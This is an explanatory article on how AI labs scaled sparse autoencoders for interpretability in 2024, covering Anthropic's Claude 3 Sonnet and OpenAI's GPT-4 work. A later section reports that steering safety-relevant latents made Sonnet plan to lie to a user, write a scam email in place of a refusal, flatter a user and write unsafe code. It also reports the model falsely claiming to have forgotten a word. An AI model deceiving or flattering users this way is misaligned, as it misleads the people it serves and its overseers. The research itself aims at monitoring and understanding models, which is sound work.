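# How AI laboratories scaled sparse autoencoders to production models in 2024

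## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why did the laboratories want larger ones?

A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer neural network trained to split another network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The other network, the *subject model*, is usually a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text. Sparse autoencoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

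In the autumn of 2023 two groups showed that the method worked on very small language models. In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained far larger autoencoders. Anthropic and OpenAI trained theirs on *production models*, which are the models that companies serve to customers. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, compared with about four thousand in the main 2023 example.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

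A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Most layers also contain an MLP layer, which is a block of simple units called neurons. The values that the residual stream or the neurons take for a given token are the model's *activations*. Anyone who runs the model can record all of them, but working out what they mean is harder.

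Researchers can sometimes interpret a neuron by looking for the text that activates it, but often the neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way, since there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

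The leading explanation is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this hypothesis, a *feature*, meaning a concept as the model represents it, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are almost perpendicular. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly.

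*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with colours. If red, green and blue are arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, two numbers can represent mixtures of all three, but some mixtures become indistinguishable. For example, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). The ambiguity disappears if no colour mixes more than two of the three. Superposition works when features are *sparse*, meaning that only a few are present at once.

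The trade-off improves as the number of dimensions grows. The inner product of two directions of length one measures their overlap, and is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Among n directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap (ignoring sign) is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))), or roughly 1/√d when n is much larger than d. In a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, this minimum is about 0.03, so a few active features need not interfere with one another much.

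In 2022 the evidence came from tiny artificial networks, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues now consider the evidence from trained networks ample, but add that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

Anthropic tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but gave up. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four features is present in the text, and each implies a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and responds to two features,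 the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. The alternative was to train the model as usual and untangle its activations afterwards.

### How the autoencoder works

Untangling means finding a set of directions, called a *dictionary*, so that each activation can be rebuilt by adding together a few of them in the right amounts. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and it is much older than language models. Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over stronger algorithms partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the subject model cannot use.

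The autoencoder takes an activation x with d numbers and computes a longer list z with n numbers, where n is usually much larger than d. Each entry of z is one *latent*. Anthropic's papers call these units "features", but OpenAI's word, latent, keeps the unit apart from the concept inside the model, which the unit may or may not match. In its basic form the network has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

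x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a bias b. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and adds a bias c. The result x̂ is a copy of x. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to lower the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total activity of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

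A toy sparse autoencoder has 6 latents and receives the 3-dimensional activation x = (3, 0, 2). Each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, every encoder bias is −1, and the decoder bias is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Direction · x | After bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | −2.6 | 0 |
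| 5 | (−0.8, 0, −0.6) | −3.6 | −4.6 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.8 | −2.8 | 0 |

Two latents are active. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 1 × (0, 0, 1) to get x̂ = (2, 0, 1). The copy is off by 1 in two places, so the squared error is 2. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the loss is 2.3.

The negative bias makes both values too small here, but it also keeps latents from activating when they shouldn't. For example, the activation (0, −1.2, −1.6) is exactly twice the direction of latent 4. The encoder's products are 2 for latent 4 and 0.96 each for latents 5 and 6, whose directions overlap with it. With a bias of −1, latents 5 and 6 correctly stay at zero, but latent 4 falls from 2 to 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases over millions or billions of activations to balance these two kinds of error as well as possible. The L1 penalty also lowers the values, a side effect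 known as shrinkage.

The network could avoid the penalty without changing the copy by making z tiny and the columns of D very long. To prevent this, Anthropic fixed the length of each column at one in 2023. In 2024 it let the lengths vary and instead multiplied each latent's value by the length of its column when calculating the penalty.

### The terms of measurement

L0, the number of *active latents*, is the count of nonzero entries in z for a given token, which is 2 in the toy case. A *dead latent* is one that has not activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, and it wastes computing power. *Reconstruction error* is the gap between x and x̂. It is usually measured as normalised mean squared error, which is the squared error divided by the squared error that would result if x̂ were always the average activation. If the average in the toy case were zero, this would be 2/13, or about 0.15.

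A reconstruction with a small numerical error can still lose information that the model uses for its predictions. Researchers therefore also replace x with x̂ while the subject model runs and measure the model's prediction loss, called the *downstream loss*. They often report the share of loss recovered, where 0% matches the loss from setting the activations to zero and 100% matches the loss from leaving them unchanged.

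These quantities pull against each other. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 include figures for a four-layer transformer, with 131,072 latents on its residual stream:

| Penalty weight λ | Active latents per token | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

None of this shows whether a latent means anything. To find out, researchers read the texts that activate it, or use *automated interpretability*, in which one language model writes an explanation of the latent and a model then predicts the latent's activity from that explanation alone. They can also intervene by *steering*, which means changing a model's output by setting a latent to a chosen value, or adding a direction to the model's activations, while it runs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes current steering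 as often brittle and unreliable.

The older alternative to the sparse autoencoder is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read one concept from the activations. A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. Much of the autoencoder's appeal was that it needs no labels, though this does not mean it beats a probe at a given task.

### What the small models showed in 2023

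*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) reported results on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. One training run took under an hour on a single graphics processor. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each latent, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the latent's activity. The latent's score was the correlation between predicted and true activity.

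On average, the latents scored well above single coordinates, random directions and the output of standard statistical decompositions, but their absolute scores were uneven. The first five latents in one dictionary, an unselected sample, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The advantage also shrank with depth and had nearly vanished by the last layer. The scoring method may partly explain this, because latents in late layers are often easier to understand from their effect on the output than from the text that activates them.

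Their causal evidence came from sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The researchers changed one name, recorded the latents, and copied selected values back into a run on the original sentence. They needed fewer edits to shift the prediction than they did with principal components, a standard way of choosing directions. But the autoencoder's reconstruction lost a good deal of information. Substituting it for one layer of Pythia-70M raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token, from 25 to 40.

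In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, focusing on one with 4,096 latents. One author rated 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even form a guess. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The sample was small and the rater was an insider, but a test with Claude also favoured latents. Using the explanations, Claude could tell which tokens a latent promotes 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% by chance.

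Individual latents are more persuasive evidence. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron behaved the same way. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91. The team also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with scrambled weights. This produced mostly latents that responded to single tokens or made little sense, so the structure in the original model did not come from the text alone.

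The main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss and the largest recovered 94.5%. The explanations fitted weak activations less well than strong ones. A one-layer model is also an easy case, because its only MLP layer acts almost directly on the output. The team acknowledged that this might limit how far the results would generalise.

### The case for going larger

"Larger" meant two things, a larger subject model and a larger dictionary, and the safety hopes called for both.

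Anthropic wanted to use features inside a model to monitor and steer it, for example by watching for a particular feature to activate, or by turning one up or down to change the model's behaviour. But a one-layer transformer has no behaviour worth guarding against. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from April 2024, made the same point. It described finding safety-relevant features as an ambition of the field, but probably out of reach on the small models the team was studying.

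The most demanding goal was enumerative safety, a term used by Elhage and colleagues. With a complete list of a model's features, one might guarantee that the model would not do certain things, such as deceive its users. Cunningham and colleagues called this an ambitious dream and hoped their method was a step towards it. An incomplete list would weaken the guarantee, so a model that has learned millions of concepts needs a dictionary large enough to include them.

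OpenAI's argument for size was similar. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reasoned that because language models learn many concepts, an autoencoder must be very large to recover them all. They worked in the company's Superalignment group, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, but they named a modest use for the features, which was to help with interpretability research.

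Larger dictionaries also seemed to capture finer distinctions. When Bricken and colleagues increased the number of latents from 512 to 4,096, a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three. One of the three responded to base64 that encoded readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recall in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a major concern at the time was that sparse autoencoders might not scale feasibly to state-of-the-art models, and so might contribute nothing practical to safety. Scaling could have failed because of engineering problems alone, or because large models operate in some fundamentally different way.

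In October 2023, Anthropic published *Decomposing language models into understandable components* to accompany the one-layer results. The company wrote that for the first time it felt the next primary obstacle "is engineering rather than science". The engineering was difficult. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary 100 times as wide as a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the subject model had.

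But their paper is more cautious than the announcement. It lists two unsolved problems: how dictionary size and training data should grow with the subject model, and how to recognise a good feature, which is a scientific question that more computing power cannot settle.

### Trials before the large runs

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 reported dictionaries for an eight-layer transformer. The transformer's middle layers yielded more abstract latents than a one-layer model had, including one for descriptions of conflict between people. The team also had preliminary results on models with billions of parameters, where some latents responded to the same concept in many languages.

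The main obstacle was dead latents, which could make up more than half of a very large autoencoder even when the team periodically reset them. The January remedy, "ghost grads", added a term to the loss that let training change dead latents, but it roughly doubled the computation required. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024, the team reported that the method had little benefit on larger models and that a bug in its code had improved the results. The team also attributed dead latents to the L1 penalty, which it said killed them before they found a useful direction. A gentler penalty recovered more of the loss but produced latents that were much harder to interpret.

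By April the team had dropped both resetting and ghost grads. With the revised penalty and other changes to training, it trained dictionaries with single-digit millions of latents, of which under 1% were dead. A month later, however, Templeton and colleagues reported that about 35% of the latents were dead in a dictionary of four million trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Sparse autoencoders were also becoming more useful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for March 2024 describe an 18-layer model completing the sentence "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From that one example, the researchers picked out a basketball latent and traced which later parts of the model acted on it. Earlier methods had needed hundreds or thousands of examples.

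Google DeepMind was at an earlier stage. In April 2024 its interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling autoencoders to larger models and doing basic science on them. The team's largest reported test used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, with dictionaries of 131,072 latents, most of them dead. Replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's copy raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06.

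The team used steering to check whether the latents were real. An existing method pushed the model towards angry text by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". Using a single anger latent instead steered the model more for the same damage to its predictions. For weddings, however, a vector built from the latents that looked relevant steered much worse than the original vector, and some latents that mattered made no obvious sense.

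Google DeepMind wrote that it was unsure how useful such research would be for safety, and that it had no really good way to compare autoencoders other than slow manual analysis. Anthropic was in much the same position, since its April recipe aimed to lower training loss, which the team said was not the ultimate objective.

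## What did Anthropic train on Claude 3 Sonnet, and what did it find?

In May 2024 Anthropic applied its April recipe for sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its production models. Templeton and colleagues reported the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and posted the paper to arXiv in May 2026. The autoencoders produced millions of latents. Many responded to a recognisable concept, and turning one up or down often changed the model's output to match.

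### The three dictionaries

The team trained all its dictionaries on the residual stream at a single point, about halfway through the model. Covering every layer would have taken far more compute, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract features. They also suspected that some features span several layers. The residual stream sums the outputs of earlier layers, so it combines the parts of such a feature, except any that later layers add.

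The training data was text similar to part of Sonnet's own training data. It contained no images and no conversations between a user and an assistant, the format in which people normally use Sonnet.

The team followed the recipe Anthropic had published in April and multiplied all activations by one constant so that their average length was √d, where d is the number of dimensions. This gives a penalty weight λ roughly the same effect in models of different sizes. For Sonnet, the team set λ to 5 and used power laws from smaller runs to decide how long to train.

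| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, which is under one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, 32 times as many as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

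Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of latents per residual stream dimension, and it left the units off some plots. The sample texts in the paper come mostly from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections, rather than from Anthropic's own training data. Anthropic also left out sample texts for some latents because the material was too unpleasant.

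Outside researchers cannot rerun the experiments, because neither Sonnet nor the dictionaries are public. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using open autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer. They report in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the basic results held up, but steering was fragile and some labels were misleading. For example, one latent labeled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin".

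### How the team found particular latents

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so the researchers needed ways to search for the ones they wanted. The simplest was to run a single prompt on the topic and list the latents with the highest activity on a chosen token. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were latents for:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
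- words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges
- landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

Labels written by a language model made such lists quick to scan.

Searching with a single prompt often turned up latents for grammar, punctuation or particular words instead of the topic. The researchers therefore kept only the latents that were active on every prompt in one set and, often, inactive on a second set. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.

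Comparing inputs was even more important for images, because some latents activated strongly on many unrelated pictures. When the researchers discarded latents that were active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift, the Golden Gate Bridge latent ranked first for a picture of the bridge. In one case, they trained a linear classifier on the latents' activity across a small set of secure and vulnerable programs to find latents that distinguished the two.

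### Attribution, ablation and the Kobe Bryant prompt

A latent can be very active on a prompt and still have little influence on the next word, so the team also searched for latents by their effect on the output. Its main example was the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento, and Sonnet answers correctly. The model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals was Albany. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers looked for latents that raised Sacramento's score relative to Albany's.

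The direct method is *ablation*, in which the researchers set one latent to zero at one token, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the difference between the two scores changes. This captures the latent's full effect but requires a separate run for every active latent at every token.

*Attribution* is a faster estimate:

attribution of latent i = zᵢ × (Dᵢ · g)

Here zᵢ is the latent's activity and Dᵢ is its direction in the dictionary. The vector g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score difference changes with each number in the residual stream. It only has to be calculated once for all the latents.

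In the toy autoencoder from the previous section, the active latents had values 2 and 1 and directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If g is (0.5, 0, −0.2), their attributions are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × −0.2 = −0.2. The first latent pushes the model toward Sacramento, and the second pushes it slightly toward Albany.

Attribution only estimates a latent's effect, because it treats the rest of the model as if it were linear. The team checked the estimates on two prompts by ablating each active latent. Attributions had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ablation effects, compared with only 0.12 for the latents' activity.

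The five latents with the largest ablation effects on the Bryant prompt were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are the concepts a person would need to work out the answer. Most of them would have been easy to miss in a ranking by activity, where the Lakers latent came 70th, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

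The researchers then asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the correct answer is Boston. The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivals, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect. This is good evidence that the latents played specific parts in the calculation rather than just responding to the general subject.

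The second, simpler prompt in the check was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The two latents that most raised the probability of "sad" relative to "happy" were one for people wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

The team described the Bryant prompt as somewhat cherry-picked. With a different alternative to Sacramento, the method could pick out latents more related to trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, it found mainly latents tied to the wording of the input or output, perhaps because the intermediate steps happened in other layers. Even in the successful case, the method produced only a list of latents. Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the work that researchers still had to find the circuits that connect them.

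### How the team steered the model

Steering lets researchers test a latent in contexts where it is normally inactive. To avoid the damage that the autoencoder's imperfect copy would do, the team began by splitting each activation x into two parts, the copy x̂ and the error x − x̂. It then *clamped* one latent, meaning that it fixed the latent at a chosen value v, rebuilt the copy, and added back the original error. The two steps together amount to a simple formula:

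x′ = x + (v − zᵢ)Dᵢ

In the toy case, x was (3, 0, 2) and the copy was (2, 0, 1), so the error is (1, 0, 1). Clamping the inactive latent with direction (0, 1, 0) to 5 changes the copy to (2, 5, 1). Adding the error restores what the autoencoder failed to capture and gives (3, 5, 2), which is the original activation plus five units of the new direction.

The team made this change at every token in both the user's prompt and the model's reply. It expressed values as multiples, such as 5×, of the latent's highest activity on the training data. It could also clamp a latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces.

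To get interesting results, the researchers usually had to set a latent to a value outside its observed range. They suspected this was because related latents are normally active together, while steering changes only one. They typically tried values between −10× and 10×, and the strength needed varied from latent to latent. At extremes such as 100×, the output typically became nonsense, for example one token repeated endlessly. In its October 2024 follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering*, Anthropic warned that even its standard method may put the model into states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for it. Steering can therefore show that a direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the latent does at ordinary strengths.

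### Code errors and addition

The team studied programming because one can say precisely whether code is correct. One latent in the smallest dictionary activated almost continuously on a misspelled variable, "rihgt" instead of "right", in a short Python function. It might have been responding to Python or to typing errors in general, so the researchers tested it on other inputs.

| Input | Did the latent activate? |
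|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and Scheme, two other programming languages | Yes |
| "turn rihgt" in directions written in English | No |
| Division by zero in Python | Yes |
| A call asking a function to repeat a word −1 times | Yes |

In the wider sample of texts, the latent also activated on array overflows, the false statement 1 == 2 and programs that exit with an error code. The team concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code. They had not shown that it covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many other latents represent errors too.

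When the researchers steered the latent to 3×, Sonnet responded to correct code with an error message for a nonexistent bug. At −5×, it ignored a real bug and gave the result that correct code would have produced. When they also added ">>>", the sign that Python is ready for a new line of code, to the end of the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the function without the bug. They noted that this last result depended on the details of the prompt.

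Another latent activated on the names of functions that perform addition. It was active on a function called "bar" if the function added its two inputs, but not if it multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" contained no addition but called another function that performed it. A latent that responded only to the plus sign would not show this pattern.

The researchers then gave Sonnet a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked for its output. Sonnet normally answered 2. With the addition latent at 5×, it answered 3 and said that the function returned the sum of its inputs. This explanation suggests that steering affected how the model represented the function and did not just make the digit 3 more likely.

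### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known latent comes from the largest dictionary. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while some weaker ones were on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Anthropic tested the latent's specificity by having Claude 3 Opus grade how well sample texts fitted its label. Texts that activated the latent strongly fitted better than those that activated it weakly.

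The latent also activated on pictures of the bridge, even though the team had trained the dictionary only on text. The researchers tested the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each language, this latent had the highest average activity of any in the dictionary.

Latents with similar directions tended to have related meanings. Near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Anthropic found latents for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, Alfred Hitchcock's film set in San Francisco.

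With the latent at 10×, Sonnet answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", instead of saying that it was an AI model without one. In the same week, Anthropic put a steered model called Golden Gate Claude on its website for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended paying the toll to drive across the bridge. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) published a recipe from the demonstration, in which the cook wipes away any fog before pouring warm chocolate over the bridge. A notice on the site warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

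Anthropic said it had neither given the model hidden instructions to act as a bridge nor trained it on extra data. It called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The demonstration showed convincingly that the latent affects what the model writes. But the change in behaviour was less surgical, since the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions.

Ronge and colleagues got similar effects on Llama 3.1 with a coffee latent. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but completed it with coffee when steered. A tennis latent was harder to steer with. The unsteered model gave baseball as its favourite sport, a low steering strength changed this to soccer, and only a higher strength produced tennis. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had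 little effect.

### Latents relevant to safety

Templeton and colleagues also looked for latents related to ways a model might cause harm, and found some for security flaws, racism and sexism, flattery, deception, seizing power, biological weapons and fraud. Clamping several of these latents changed Sonnet's behaviour.

| Latent | Value | Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5× | A program that reserves one byte too few for a piece of text and never frees the memory |
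| Scam emails | 10× | An email asking for $1,000,000, in place of a refusal |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Lavish praise for a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5× | Written reasoning that included a plan to lie to the user |
| AI assistant | −2× | "I am a person who is here to help you" |

In the most extreme case, the team steered a latent for hatred and slurs at 20×, and Sonnet alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The team found this unnerving, but added that it did not mean the model would write racist things in normal operation, because steering might be forcing it to do something it had been trained to resist.

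One experiment used latents to correct a false statement. When the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, it normally claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word on request. They noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they clamped that latent at 2×, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

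The researchers saw this as an advantage of dictionaries, because they might not have thought to look for internal conflict. In an informal comparison on seven other cases, steering with latents also mostly worked better than steering with directions built from one or two examples. But the forgetting experiment used a single prompt for which the researchers already knew the truth, so it did not test whether the same latents could reveal a lie that nobody suspected.

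The researchers also asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and removed latents that were active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for ghosts and souls, robots, being trapped, insincerely claiming to be fine, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The team warned against taking this list as evidence of malicious goals or consciousness. For instance, a model might use latents for emotions when telling a user that it has no emotions.

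The same warning applied to all the safety-relevant latents. The authors pointed out that a model can know what lies are, and even be able to tell them, without doing so in practice. A model that has learned from many stories of betrayal will probably represent betrayal, however it behaves. Anthropic likewise wrote in its announcement that the praise latent showed that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it would be. The authors also said they had shown only that many of the latents were plausibly useful for safety, not that any of them were. They thought it would be more informative to study when such latents activate, for example during jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), than to show that they exist.

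The paper noted that latents could also mislead if their effects differed from what the texts that activate them suggest. The team had seen no evidence of this in May, but Anthropic reported some in October. It had steered 29 latents related to social bias and politics and measured the results with multiple-choice tests. Raising a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also its age bias score by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

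More encouragingly, steering with latents for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of one test. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 also had little effect on the model's general knowledge, although accuracy fell sharply at more extreme values.

Ronge and colleagues object that the model might keep its general knowledge only because the steering has little effect on anything. This is a fair criticism of the knowledge test alone, but Anthropic measured large effects within the same range, such as a 50% increase in anti-abortion answers from steering with the anti-abortion latent. Knowledge tests may still miss other kinds of damage. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that steering substantially degraded a model's performance even when it controlled the intended behaviour.

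## How did OpenAI train 16 million latents on GPT-4?

In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI announced a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with a rule that fixes the number of active latents, and found a way to stop latents from dying with little extra compute. Only 7% of the latents in their largest autoencoder were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Their paper later appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

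### The subject models and the data

The researchers studied GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a series of increasingly large models that share GPT-4's architecture, ending with GPT-4 itself. They ran many of their tests only on GPT-2 small, so many of the results were not checked on GPT-4.

OpenAI used the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, later than the midpoint Anthropic used in Sonnet. The researchers expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small they used layer 8, three quarters of the way through, after early results on the last layer were worse.

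The subject model read text in passages of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. The researchers took each activation, subtracted the average of its coordinates, and rescaled the result to length one. Without rescaling, the first token of a passage would have had far too much influence, because in most layers of GPT-2 small its activation is more than ten times as long as those of the other tokens.

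OpenAI trained the largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. Its batches usually contained 131,072 tokens, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier work. The larger batches made it easier to divide the training among many processors. Even so, OpenAI ran out of compute before the largest autoencoder's error had stopped falling.

### Keeping only the k largest latents

An L1 penalty controls sparsity indirectly. Researchers choose its weight, λ, but learn how many latents are active on a typical token only after training the autoencoder. OpenAI chose an older design that sets this number in advance. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) kept only the k highest values in the hidden layer and classified images more accurately than with several rival methods.

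In the notation used for the basic autoencoder, OpenAI's version is:

z = TopK(E(x − c))

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The TopK function keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. This guarantees sparsity, so the loss contains only the squared error. There is no sparsity coefficient λ to tune, and autoencoders with the same k are easy to compare.

The toy autoencoder from the first section, which copied (3, 0, 2) as (2, 0, 1), shows the difference. In the table, it has the same six directions but uses TopK instead of an encoder bias of −1.

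| Activation | k | Values kept | Copy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 2) | 1 | 3 | (3, 0, 0) | 4 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 2 | 3 and 2 | (3, 0, 2) | 0 |
| (0, −1.2, −1.6) | 1 | 2 | (0, −1.2, −1.6) | 0 |
| (0, −1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 2 and 0.96 | (−0.77, −1.2, −2.18) | 0.92 |

With the right k, the copy is exact in both cases. But the first activation needs two latents and the second needs one, so no single k suits both. In the last row, TopK has to activate a second latent that should be inactive.

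### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derive the amount of shrinkage from the simplest possible case. There is one feature, and it has strength 1 whenever it is present. If the autoencoder gives it the value a, the loss is:

(a − 1)² + λa

The loss, (a − 1)² + λa, is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, for example, a perfect copy (a = 1) has a loss of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, while a = 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. Training therefore settles on 0.8, even though the autoencoder could learn the true value. Without the penalty, the loss is (a − 1)², which is lowest at a = 1.

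The L1 penalty reduces every feature's learned value by the same amount, λ/2, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 5 loses 4%, a feature of strength 1 loses 20%, and a feature weaker than 0.2 is set to zero.

Wright and Sharkey also measured shrinkage in Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the autoencoder's copies of the activations were on average less than 90% as long as the originals. They then retrained the decoder without the penalty, which removed about 24% of the perplexity that the autoencoder had added. Shrinkage was therefore a real problem but probably not the main source of error. Under the simple derivation, a feature's frequency should not affect shrinkage, but in Pythia-70M it did.

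Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK avoids shrinking the latents' values. They froze the decoder and the set of active latents, then searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, these values tended to be higher than the encoder's, as one would expect if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK autoencoders, the differences were smaller and about equally split between increases and decreases.

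The corrected ReLU autoencoders still reconstructed activations less accurately than the TopK ones, so TopK must have another advantage, perhaps in which latents it selects or which directions it learns. Its lead over ReLU also grew with the number of latents. TopK roughly matched Google DeepMind's Gated autoencoder on reconstruction error but beat it on downstream loss.

### Changing k after training

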